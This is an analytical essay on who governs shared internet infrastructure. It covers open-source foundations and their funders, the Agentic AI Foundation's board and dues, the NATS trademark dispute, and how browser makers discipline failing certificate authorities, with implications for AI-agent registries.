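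Kubernetes stopped maintaining Ingress NGINX in March 2026. Existing copies still worked, but the project would no longer fix new flaws in them. The committees warned that no alternative was a drop-in replacement. Companies that had never contributed to Ingress NGINX now had to pay their own engineers to move away from it, with about four months' notice. The project might have lasted longer if some of those companies had each lent an engineer for a few weeks a year, but they could free ride, as OpenSSL's users had.

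External Secrets Operator is a CNCF project that fetches passwords and keys from a secure store and passes them to programs running on Kubernetes. It had sponsors, but its maintainers still paused official releases in August 2025. Several of them had burned out, which left roughly one active person looking after software that large companies were using to handle their passwords.

Sponsors can pay for code review only if someone suitable is willing to do it. Training a newcomer takes an experienced maintainer's time, which the project had run out of. Pausing releases helped more than the donations had, because users saw what they were about to lose. Volunteers came forward, and releases resumed that autumn.

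### Money, people, authority and successors

The three projects were short of different things, and a foundation supplied only some of them:

| What a project needs | PHP | Ingress NGINX | External Secrets Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly: grants and paid contractors, but too few | The CNCF had money, but it didn't pay for a team here | Yes: sponsors, within a foundation |
| Skilled people | A few, whom the foundation paid full time | No: one or two volunteers | No: about one active maintainer at the pause |
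| Authority to decide | Not at first: the security team needed consensus | Yes: Kubernetes committees could retire it | Yes: the maintainers could stop releases |
| A successor | Partly: new recruits, but few people know the core | No: InGate was never finished | Not in advance: volunteers came after the pause |

Money is the easiest thing for a foundation to supply, because it has a bank account and can apply for grants. It can turn some of that money into skilled work if it starts early. PHP's three developers were useful in August because they already knew the core. A foundation that started looking for such people on August 11 would probably still have been looking when the flaws leaked.

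A foundation can supply authority without spending much, but someone has to write down who decides when the experts disagree. Kubernetes had committees that could make an unpopular decision and announce a date. PHP's security team had more money behind it than Ingress NGINX's two volunteers, yet it couldn't agree on a repair. Authority doesn't guarantee a good result for users, though, since the Kubernetes committees used theirs to close Ingress NGINX.

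Successors were the hardest to find. Maintainers have to choose and train them while they still have the energy, but at that stage the project doesn't seem to need them. External Secrets Operator found new people only after it had stopped, and its appeal for help could easily have failed as InGate's did. Recruiting this late is also risky, as the attack on xz showed, because a project's last maintainer has little time to check who the new volunteers are.

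## Who controls a project after a company gives it to a foundation?

The PHP Foundation's leaders now step in sooner when its security team faces a complicated case, so it matters who chooses a foundation's leaders. At the Linux Foundation, which holds MCP, A2A and the Agent Name Service, the companies that pay the highest dues choose most of the board. But those companies don't control everything about a donated project, because different people usually decide what happens to its name, its budget and its code.

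### The Linux Foundation's board

The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6) trade association and an Oregon "mutual benefit" corporation, a legal form for non-profits that serve their members. Under its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024), companies join as platinum, gold or silver members. Each platinum member appoints one director, up to a total of 20. The gold members together elect three directors, and the silver members elect one. The board can appoint up to five more, including one from the Technical Advisory Board.

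If every seat were filled, platinum members would have appointed 20 of the 29 directors (69%). A platinum director must work for the company that appointed them or sit on its board, and the company can replace them at any time. Directors have a legal duty to act in what they reasonably believe to be the foundation's best interests, but a company could remove its director for putting those interests ahead of the company's.

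No group of companies under common ownership can have more than two directors, or more than one from the same membership class. The executive director, who manages the foundation, can't work for a member. These limits make it hard for one company to take over, but several large companies can still vote together.

Members vote on very little besides their own class's directors. A majority of the board can rewrite the bylaws without asking them, unless the change would reduce or remove a membership class's right to vote. Non-profits and governments can join only as associates, who have no vote.

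Until 2016, individual developers who paid the Linux Foundation $99 a year could elect two of its 16 directors. Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation* lists the other 14 seats as ten for platinum members, which each paid $500,000 a year, three for gold members and one for silver. The foundation then deleted the clause that let individual members elect directors and renamed those members "supporters". It made no official announcement, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*.

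Two directors couldn't outvote the other 14, so the change probably affected few decisions. But those two could read the budget, ask awkward questions and tell other developers the answers. The change also shows how easily a group can lose a right it can't defend. The current bylaws protect the voting rights of only platinum, gold and silver members.

### Separating the money from the code

The Linux Foundation hosts more than 900 projects, too many for its main board to oversee individually, so it puts many of them into directed funds. A directed fund is a part of the foundation with its own members, dues and governing board. The Agentic AI Foundation is one, as InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* notes.

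The governing board of a directed fund controls the money. Law Insider's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2021) states that the purpose of one such fund is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for a group of projects. The board does not make decisions about code. Under a similar agreement from the Linux Foundation, each project has its own technical charter, which sets out who oversees the technical work.

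If a company on the Agentic AI Foundation's board wanted MCP to carry less information about who is responsible for an agent, it could vote against funding work on identity. But it couldn't order MCP's maintainers to delete a field from the specification, so it would have to persuade them or employ them.

The Linux Foundation keeps some control over its directed funds. In its *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund*, the governing board needs the foundation's approval to amend the fund's charter. The same rule applies at FINOS, a fund for open-source software in finance. Under the FINOS charter, even the technical oversight committee reports to the governing board (FINOS, 2024).

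The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page also refers to a charter, but the index of the foundation's website listed no page for one in October 2026. The charter may be public somewhere else, but it should be easy to find, because a small distributor would check it first to learn whether the board can overrule the technical committee, or how large a majority it needs.

### Who pays and who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

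Early press accounts gave annual fees of $350,000 for platinum members and $200,000 for gold, which match the Agentic AI Foundation's price list for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Companies that don't belong pay $20,000 more. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. Platinum membership guarantees a board seat, but all eight platinum places are taken, so no other company can buy a guaranteed seat.

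Each platinum member has one seat on the governing board. The gold members share one seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify has held since January 2026. David Nalley of AWS is the chair, and April Kyle Nassi of Google is the treasurer.

We can estimate what each tier pays for its votes. *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* (It's FOSS) lists 18 gold and 23 silver members at launch. Another 18 gold and 79 silver members joined in February, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that four gold, 27 silver and 12 associate members joined in May.

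| Tier | Members, May 2026 | Estimated dues a year | Share of dues | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $2.8 million | 23% | 8 |
| Gold | 40 | $8.0 million | 66% | 1 |
| Silver | 129 | $1.3 million | 11% | None guaranteed |
| Associate | 12 | Nothing | 0% | None |

(The members add up to 189, while the foundation announced 190. The estimate uses the price for existing Linux Foundation members and assumes that silver members pay $10,000 on average. Even if they all paid the minimum of $5,000, the platinum share would be below 25%.)

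Platinum members therefore have eight of the nine votes but pay less than a quarter of the dues. Each platinum member pays $350,000 and has its own vote, while the gold members together pay about $8 million and share one. If the board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, the gold representative's vote decides the outcome only when the platinum members split four to four. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed nobody from Block, so one platinum seat may have been empty.

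Companies that build or sell agents hold six or eight of the nine votes, depending on how broadly we define them. AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell agents or access to the models behind them, and Block created goose, which makes six (67%). The count rises to eight (89%) if we include Cloudflare, which hosts servers that agents use, and Shopify, where Wu's job includes building assistants for online merchants. Only Bloomberg is mainly a user, although its engineers also help maintain Agent Router.

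The eight platinum members and the 22 gold members that joined in February and May together pay $7.2 million in dues. Seven of those gold members clearly sell agents or products made for them: Diagrid, GoDaddy, Huawei, Keycard, ServiceNow, UiPath and Workato. Along with the six platinum companies, they pay $3.5 million, or 49%. A looser count that leaves out only Bloomberg and the six gold members in finance and payments gives 78%. On either count, companies that build or sell agents have a larger share of the votes than of the dues.

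The five companies on the board that sell access to AI models (AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a majority if they vote together.

They also have five of the eight seats on the technical committee, because the board gave each platinum member one seat. The committee sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its chair is from Anthropic and its co-chair is from Microsoft. Anyone can watch its meetings (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). But the separation between money and technical decisions is weaker than it sounds, because the same eight companies fill both the board and the committee.

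The hospital in the glove example would have a hard time getting a vote. If it is a non-profit, it could join free as an associate, like Consumer Reports and the US Army, and take part in discussions. If it is a business with 3,000 employees, it would pay $40,000 as a silver member, plus its Linux Foundation dues, and still have no guaranteed seat. To get onto the board, it would have to pay $200,000 for gold membership and then win an election against about 40 other companies. (The rule that non-profits can only be associates of the Linux Foundation may be looser in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, as a silver member.)

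### What changed when Meta gave up PyTorch

A company may give a project away to get other companies to work on it. PyTorch, a free library for building and training AI models, is a good test of whether they do. Meta controlled PyTorch until September 2022, then moved it to the Linux Foundation with little warning.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used PyTorch's transfer to a foundation to separate the right to use a technology from the right to decide its future. These rights often change together. But PyTorch had been open source for nearly its whole existence, so anyone could already use it, and the transfer changed only who decided its future.

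Yue and Nagle collected contributions to PyTorch on GitHub, a website where developers share code, from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third of the 4,138 contributors they found worked for Meta, and those employees made over 70% of the changes. Another 964 contributors worked at 72 other important companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and Microsoft, and made about 7%.

The researchers estimated the effect of the transfer using difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. For illustration, suppose chip makers' activity rose by 30% after the transfer while that of occasional contributors rose by 5%. The estimated effect of the transfer would be 25 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

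Participation from outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed up. Meta's rose at first and then fell sharply, so the total number of contributors increased only slightly. The lasting increase came from chip makers. App developers and cloud providers, which use PyTorch in their own products, contributed no more than before.

Yue and Nagle explain this with the hold-up problem from economics. A chip maker has to spend a lot of engineering time making PyTorch run well on its chips, and that work is of little use anywhere else. While Meta controlled PyTorch, it could have waited until the chip maker had done the work and then steered the project to suit its own plans. App developers had less to lose, so the transfer made less difference to them.

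ChatGPT was released two months after the transfer, and the boom that followed might have attracted chip makers even if the transfer hadn't happened. Yue and Nagle therefore ran another comparison with contributors to TensorFlow, a similar library that Google controls, and found the same result. The fall in Meta's contributions is harder to interpret, because Meta announced 11,000 layoffs that November. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no part in designing or analysing the study.

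The chip makers responded by putting their own engineers' time into PyTorch, which is good evidence that they trusted the Linux Foundation to restrain Meta. But the study measured participation, so it doesn't show who won disagreements. If companies that made 7% of the changes made a quarter more, they would still account for less than a tenth of the total. Meta's engineers probably kept much of their influence because they did so much of the work.

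### How Synadia tried to take NATS back

The company Synadia gave NATS, software that passes messages between programs, to the CNCF in 2018. In April 2025, Synadia tried to take it back. It planned to put the NATS server under a licence that restricts commercial use and makes the code open source only after a delay of up to four years. Its lawyers gave the CNCF two weeks to hand over the project's web address and GitHub repository, where the code is kept.

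Synadia had done most of the work on the NATS server, and its exit proposal put its share of contributions at more than 97%. CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the Integrity of Open Source* (2025) answers that over 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS. Both figures could be right if most of those organisations made small changes or worked on other parts of the project.

The dispute centered on a trademark, which lets its owner decide who may offer software under a name. The CNCF's charter requires every project to transfer its trademarks to the Linux Foundation, and Synadia had promised in writing to do so. But Major League Baseball objected to the name because "Nats" is also short for the Washington Nationals, and the objection delayed the transfer. The CNCF paid for legal help and later reimbursed Synadia $10,000 for its registration costs. Synadia settled the baseball dispute but kept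 the trademarks. Seven years after the donation, Synadia argued that owning the trademarks entitled it to the rest of the project.

This history comes mostly from the CNCF, which had an interest in the outcome, though it published Synadia's demand letter and proof of the payment. The CNCF refused to hand anything over, asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations, and appealed for new maintainers. It also pointed out that Synadia could fork NATS under another name. The software company Grafana had already forked a CNCF project called Cortex to create Mimir, and other developers still maintain Cortex.

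The two sides settled on May 1. Synadia agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, according to CNCF (2025), and NATS stayed in the CNCF. Derek Collison, Synadia's chief executive, attributed the settlement to "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness" in Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*. Public criticism seems to have mattered more than the law, since Synadia backed down before the trademark office could rule.

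A foundation should get clear ownership of a project's trademark when it accepts the project, while the company still wants something from the foundation. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks at the Agentic AI Foundation. If those include MCP's trademark, Anthropic would find it much harder to do what Synadia tried.

But the trademark wouldn't have kept Synadia's programmers working on NATS. If they had left, the CNCF would have had a well-known name but few people who understood the server, so it urgently needed new maintainers.

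People can also leave without any dispute. In August 2025 the founders of Styra, the company that created Open Policy Agent, moved to Apple with many of their colleagues. Apple didn't need anyone's permission to hire them. The CNCF kept the project, but some of the people who knew it best now worked for a company that uses the policy engine instead of one that sells it.

### Do the funders' seats amount to capture?

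The argument that the Agentic AI Foundation is captured starts with its board, where companies that build or sell agents have at least six of the nine seats. A strict oversight layer would restrain these companies, which benefit when agents are easy to connect and customers trust them by default. A hospital harmed by an agent's mistakes has no vote, though it wants slower approval, better records and someone to complain to.

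The board could favour its members without breaking any rules, for example by paying for new ways to connect agents every year and never paying for an appeals process. None of the foundation's ten projects settles disputes, which fits this pattern. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the founding companies "want to make a market here". *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026) invites companies to join by promising that the foundation wants members "holding the pen".

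None of this proves capture. The founding companies gave the projects they had, which happened to be tools for building and connecting agents. Within its first three months, the foundation also set up working groups on identity and trust, on security and privacy, and on regulation, and members of every tier can take part. The evidence of capture would be stronger if the board refused to fund a workable proposal for tighter oversight that the maintainers supported.

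The Linux Foundation's main reply is that project maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. This protects MCP from direct orders by the board, but maintainers have employers too. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is both a core maintainer of MCP and a member of the governing board, and one of MCP's two lead maintainers works at Anthropic. At NATS, the maintainers who voted in private to leave the CNCF were affiliated with Synadia. Their independence from the foundation helped the company, while the foundation protected other users. Technical autonomy therefore helps protect a project from an overbearing board but is a poor defence against a company that employs most of the programmers.

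Another argument is that rival companies watch each other, so no member can steer the foundation alone. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee, and no employer can have more than two seats. Google created Kubernetes, but it can't get a majority however many engineers it assigns to the project. Two companies acting together still could, with four seats between them. Chip makers contributed more to PyTorch once Meta was no longer in charge, which suggests that companies take this kind of protection seriously.

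Rivalry helps much less when the rivals want the same thing. Sometimes that is good for everyone, as in January 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic combined their work into a shared extension to MCP that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. But if the foundation ran the registry in the glove example, shared interests could hurt the hospital. Google would object if Microsoft tried to have a Google customer's sales agent removed, but the two companies might well vote together against a proposal to make the maker of a faulty purchasing agent pay for the hospital's 18,000 extra boxes of gloves.

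Users also have the right to fork a project. Grafana's split from Cortex shows that this works when a company has enough engineers and is willing to use a new name. Synadia had the engineers but fought to keep the old name, which suggests how much of a project's value lies outside its code. The hospital is in a far weaker position. It could copy MCP's specification and add stricter rules, but ChatGPT and Claude would go on using the original, and a live registry would be even harder to copy. Google and Microsoft could make the other members listen by threatening to leave MCP for a fork, because many agents would go with them, but both companies already have seats on the board.

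## Who can discipline a certificate authority that fails?

Certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for who controls a website. Browser makers have much the same power over them as Google and Microsoft have over MCP. If Chrome stops accepting a CA's certificates, visitors to websites that use them see a full-page warning, and the websites' owners soon buy certificates from another CA. Browser makers have used this power several times since 2011.

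### Any authority can vouch for any website

When someone at the hospital opens the distributor's website, the browser checks that a trusted certificate authority (CA) signed the certificate, but not that the distributor chose that CA. Any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker who breaks into the least careful one can impersonate any website, including those that bought their certificates from a more careful CA.

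The programme of 29C3, a hacker conference held in 2012, put the number of CAs at 650, in 54 jurisdictions. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of a serious break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of CAs, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999^650 ≈ 48%.

With 65 equally careful CAs it would be about 6%. Removing a bad CA therefore protects people who have never heard of it.

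Certificate authorities (CAs) have little market incentive to be careful. The distributor pays for the certificate, but a visitor who types a password into a fake site bears much of the loss. Paying more for a careful CA doesn't protect the distributor much, because a thief can get a certificate for the same site from a careless one.

The market study *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* found no race to the bottom in which the cheapest and sloppiest CA won all the business. In the early 2010s, three companies had issued about 75% of the certificates in use on public websites, and prices varied enormously. The leading brand charged around $1,000 for a type of certificate that GoDaddy sold for $100. Some of the extra money bought a well-known name, help with managing certificates, and some protection against browsers removing the CA, since they would hesitate to drop one that so many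 websites used.

Competition can still lower standards in ways that don't show up in the price. A bank with thousands of certificates doesn't want to replace them all in a week because of a technical mistake, so it may prefer a CA that allows extra time. A stricter CA then risks losing the bank's business.

### Audits, common rules and root programs

Through their root programs, browser makers keep lists of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) and require each CA to hire and pay an auditor every year. A clean report doesn't guarantee much. DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, for example, passed its audits before an intruder took over its systems in 2011. Even after a bad audit, a CA's certificates keep working unless a browser maker acts on the report.

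The CA/Browser Forum writes the common rules. For example, a CA must revoke most wrongly issued certificates within five days. CAs and browser makers vote as separate groups, so either group can block a new rule. But browser makers can also set stricter rules of their own. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit in Safari the next year, and it became the standard because few websites were willing to lose Safari's users.

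Only the root programs can end a CA's business. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA to provide value to Chrome's users "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion", and Google decides whether it does. Google acknowledges in the policy that no single organisation, itself included, can grant exceptions to the Forum's rules, but it adds stricter rules of its own. From September 2027, Chrome will trust no more than two root certificates from each CA. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, moved its customers to new roots in November 2026 to prepare.

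### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a small certificate authority, but the Dutch government relied on it for online services. In the summer of 2011 an intruder created 531 false certificates for sites including Google, Facebook and the CIA. The company kept the breach secret. According to 29C3's programme, browsers went on trusting DigiNotar for 90 days, which let attackers intercept the communications of 300,000 Iranians. Investigators later found it had no antivirus software and had missed 30 critical updates.

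The breach became public at the end of August. The major browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. But the Dutch authorities, who had taken over the company's operations, persuaded Microsoft to delay its update so that services using the certificates would keep working. The government had a duty to protect the public, but it was also a DigiNotar customer and would be hurt if the certificates were rejected quickly.

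Symantec was much larger, and in January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. That year Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and Symantec admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google found more within minutes by searching public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded mildly, requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

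A new complaint appeared on a public mailing list on January 19, 2017. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without supervising them properly. In March, Google wrote that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and told SC Magazine that only 127 were wrong. The two companies may have been counting different things, since Google worried that nobody could rely on the checks behind the rest.

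Google first proposed to shorten the life of Symantec's certificates in stages, down to nine months. It softened the plan in May after meeting the company, dropping the nine-month limit but requiring other companies to issue certificates on Symantec's behalf (relayed in Markham 2017, *Google Plan for Symantec posted*). Symantec welcomed the reduced disruption and then decided to sell the business to DigiCert. Under Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the last of the old certificates around October 23, 2018, 21 months after the complaint.

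Mozilla took even longer to distrust Symantec's certificates in Firefox. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that well over 1% of the million most popular websites were still using Symantec certificates, although DigiCert was offering free replacements.

Entrust's mistake in 2024 looked trivial by comparison. About 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the customer's legal identity, lacked a required link to Entrust's policies. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust argued that the missing link didn't affect security, kept issuing the faulty certificates and proposed changing the rule. After an outcry it agreed to revoke them, but it had dealt with only 55% after 44 days.

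The largest customers delayed replacing their certificates. In Paul van Brouwershaven's incident report *Entrust* (2024), Entrust says its customers' reasons included the Easter holidays, the end of a financial quarter and the effort of replacing certificates by hand. When 910 of the 944 affected customers had finished, almost a third of the certificates were still in use, and JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Bank of America held 69% of those.

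Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on June 27 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. Mozilla followed a month later. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) noted that Entrust's latest promises were much like those it had made in 2020 and broken. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's Wilkinson (2024) admitted that the company had given customers extensions that the rules didn't allow. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another CA, in January 2025 (Entrust, 2025).

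### Why large authorities get more time

Browser makers acted much faster in a more recent case. A CA keeps its root keys locked away and signs websites' certificates with intermediate keys. On October 17, 2026, a researcher named Wayne showed browser makers that anyone could work out eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that one of the keys, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates that day.

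eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that it would "voluntarily withdraw" from the business. That was probably an easier decision than Symantec's, because certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026).

| Authority | Problem came to light | Browsers stopped trusting it | Delay | Business afterwards |
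|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | End of August 2011 | Early September 2011 | Days | Bankrupt |
| Symantec | January 19, 2017 | October 23, 2018, in Chrome | 21 months | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust | March 6, 2024 | November 12, 2024, in Chrome, for new certificates | 8 months | Sold to Sectigo |
| eMudhra | October 17, 2026 | October 17, 2026, in Chrome and Firefox | Same day | Closing |

The two small CAs also had the most dangerous problems, so size can't explain the whole difference. Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary are a fairer comparison, because they are smaller CAs that had a pattern of compliance failures, as Entrust did. Google announced their removal on May 30, 2025 (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025), and Chrome rejected certificates they issued after July 31. They got about two months' notice, while Entrust got four and a half. These are only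 a handful of cases, but giving the larger CA more notice fits Google's reasoning in 2017, when it feared that dropping Symantec at once would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. Google also noted that if only one browser rejects a CA, people tend to blame the browser.

Each large removal can also make the next one harder. Symantec's customers went to DigiCert, and Sectigo took over more than half a million certificates from Entrust (Sectigo, 2025). The web lost two CAs with poor records, but DigiCert and Sectigo became larger and therefore harder to remove.

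Entrust's case also shows why we can't rely on a registry to cut off its own customers. Suppose the registry in the glove example learns that a maker of sales agents has registered 3,000 of them with the wrong company details. If that maker pays a large share of the registry's fees, and hospitals would run short of supplies without its agents, the registry's staff will find good reasons to wait, and may honestly believe them. Requiring somebody to approve any extension publicly and in advance would at least make it harder for the staff to give more time only to the customers the registry most needs to keep.

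### How outsiders catch false certificates

Browser makers can punish only what they can see. Before Certificate Transparency, a CA could issue a false certificate for the distributor's website and nobody else would know unless they happened to come across it. Now the process works like this:

1. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which promises that the entry will appear soon, usually within 24 hours.
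3. The CA puts the receipts in the final certificate.
4. A visitor's browser checks the receipts and shows a warning if there are too few.
5. Monitoring services read the new entries and alert the distributor to any certificate for its domain.
6. If the distributor didn't order that certificate, it asks the CA to revoke it and can complain to the browser makers.

This process lets outsiders check a CA's account of its own mistakes. Without the logs, Google would have had to take Symantec's word that there were only 23 test certificates. But the process doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, and it leaves a thief some time to use one. It also fails completely if nobody reads the logs.

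The logs also help browser makers remove a CA gradually. To reject only new Entrust certificates, Chrome had to know when Entrust issued each one. Because a dishonest CA could write a false date on a certificate, Chrome used the dates on the logs' receipts instead.

Anyone could have recovered eMudhra's keys since April 2025, but *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) found no entries from the affected intermediates in the Certificate Transparency logs. Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari require log receipts, so the absence of entries means an attacker couldn't have used forged certificates against their users.

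Much other software has no such protection. Developers had to update programming tools such as Python and Node.js separately, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against programs that don't check the logs. Many AI agents connect through this kind of software instead of a browser. The eMudhra flaw might therefore have exposed the hospital's AI purchasing agent, even though a nurse who visited the distributor's website in Chrome was safe.

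Partial removals also work badly outside browsers. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, points out that many other programs borrow Mozilla's list of trusted CAs. If a program reads the names on the list but not the cut-off dates, it must either keep trusting all of Entrust's certificates or reject them all, including the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep accepting.

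### A charity that gives certificates away

Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, which removes the payment that tempts certificate authorities to please their customers. Its software automatically checks who controls a domain and renews the certificate. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan helped set up its parent charity, the Internet Security Research Group.

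Let's Encrypt shows that a charity can run a live service for hundreds of millions of websites. By January 2019, it had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted CAs combined. In February 2020, it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website. It has since grown to more than 500 million websites.

Let's Encrypt costs so little partly because it checks only that someone controls a domain, which a computer can do in seconds. It leaves out the hardest work, such as checking that the owner is a real medical distributor. A free registry for agents could copy the automated check, but it would need people and money to investigate impostors or hear complaints.

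Websites have also come to depend on Let's Encrypt. On February 29, 2020, it found that a bug had made it skip a check on about three million certificates. It revoked 1.7 million of them but left more than a million in place past the five-day deadline, because their owners hadn't replaced them and visitors would have seen warnings. Let's Encrypt made much the same choice as Entrust, even though it had no paying customers to please.

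Let's Encrypt, however, disclosed the bug at once, and its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the faulty ones would soon expire anyway. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum life of all website certificates to 47 days by 2029. With shorter lives, less depends on a CA's willingness to upset its customers by revoking certificates, but websites need their CA to be working every few weeks. If Let's Encrypt closed for two months, a large part of the web would lose its certificates.

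Browser makers would find it very hard to expel Let's Encrypt because so many websites use it. Google and Mozilla have also sponsored it, so they help fund a CA that they are supposed to judge. There is no sign that they have treated it leniently, but a serious failure at Let's Encrypt would test them much more than DigiNotar's did.

### The case against browsers as enforcers

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make most of the decisions about certificate authorities (CAs). Google has run its own CA since 2017, so it judges its competitors. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Under its policy, Google makes important decisions at its "sole discretion", and a CA that disagrees can't appeal to an outside body. In 2017 Google noted that Apple and Microsoft didn't announce their changes in advance.

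Removing a CA also punishes people who did nothing wrong. In the discussion of Google's Symantec proposal, one website owner complained that the earlier removal of a CA called StartCom had brought down their site and forced them to buy much more expensive certificates. After the eMudhra removal, Firefox users reported that Indian government websites wouldn't load, including the one where small businesses register (Mozilla Bugzilla, *eMudhra*, 2026). Greig describes eMudhra as one of the only Indian root CAs that the major browsers trusted. The danger justified the block in this case, but Indian officials could reasonably dislike American organisations deciding whether their citizens can reach a government website.

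Some of these concerns have good answers. Google and Mozilla publish their evidence and reasons. Symantec got a hearing and a gentler plan, and Mozilla reached its own decision about Entrust after asking the company for a report. A company can configure Chrome to trust a rejected CA on its own computers. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) observes that a browser's credibility suffers when a CA it trusts turns out to be unreliable. That gives browser makers a commercial reason to protect their users.

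But they aren't accountable in the sense used here, because nobody outside the company can reverse a bad decision. Competition between browsers helps a little. A user could leave Chrome if it removed a CA unfairly, but hardly anyone chooses a browser for its list of CAs.

### The fight over Article 45

The European Union's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and signatures, created "qualified" website certificates. These identify a site's legal owner, and the certificate authorities that issue them answer to national supervisors. Browser makers could still decide whether to accept them, but in 2021 the European Commission proposed a new Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity.

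Supporters argued that people should be able to see which company is behind a website, and that certificates issued under European law by publicly supervised CAs shouldn't depend on the approval of a few private companies. The second argument is reasonable if browser makers have too much unchecked power.

Hundreds of security researchers, along with Mozilla and civil liberties groups, opposed the plan. They feared that a government could get a CA under its influence to issue false certificates and use them to read people's web traffic, while the law prevented browsers from removing that CA. A European supervisor might act too slowly or have interests of its own. DigiNotar strongly supported their case because it had been under Dutch supervision and the Dutch authorities had asked Microsoft to wait.

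The final law, in force since May 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates, and nobody may impose further requirements on them. But a browser maker may take precautions if it has well-supported concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. It must report these concerns in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor and the CA. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. The law's preamble adds that browser makers remain free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic.

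European technical standards could satisfy both sides by letting a website use an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified one to show who owns the site. Browser makers would still decide which authorities to trust for encryption, while supervisors would decide which ones can vouch for identity.

As of 2026, EU law requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates, but no public dispute seems to have tested the exception for security concerns. The exception would clearly cover a failure like DigiNotar's. A failure like Entrust's would be harder to fit, because Google's case against Entrust rested on years of broken promises rather than one set of dangerous certificates. A supervisor might decide that a link missing from a certificate was no reason to reject it.

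### Who could play the browser's part for agents?

Browser makers already have some influence over agents, because software that borrows Mozilla's list of trusted CAs will eventually drop the ones Mozilla drops. But that list covers only ordinary website certificates, and the Agent Name Service uses private certificates to identify agents. Somebody else would have to decide when to stop trusting a registry or the CA behind it.

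A foundation could write the rules and publish a list of approved registries, but the list would have an effect only if companies' software followed it. Browser makers have power over certificate authorities because their software runs on the visitor's device and can reject certificates without the website's permission.

The closest equivalents are the companies that make popular agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They could ship each purchasing agent with a list of trusted registries and remove any registry that failed. They would have a reason to do this well, because a hospital that paid an impostor would blame the maker of its agent. However, they may also supply the distributor's sales agent, or compete with a firm whose agents the registry lists. Google has a mild version of this problem because it is a CA and also judges other CAs.

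Web networks that receive requests from agents could refuse those from a careless registry. Cloudflare already decides which signed agents to recognise, and it handles enough traffic to make the threat believable. But a registry that competed with Cloudflare's own identity checks might not trust its judgment.

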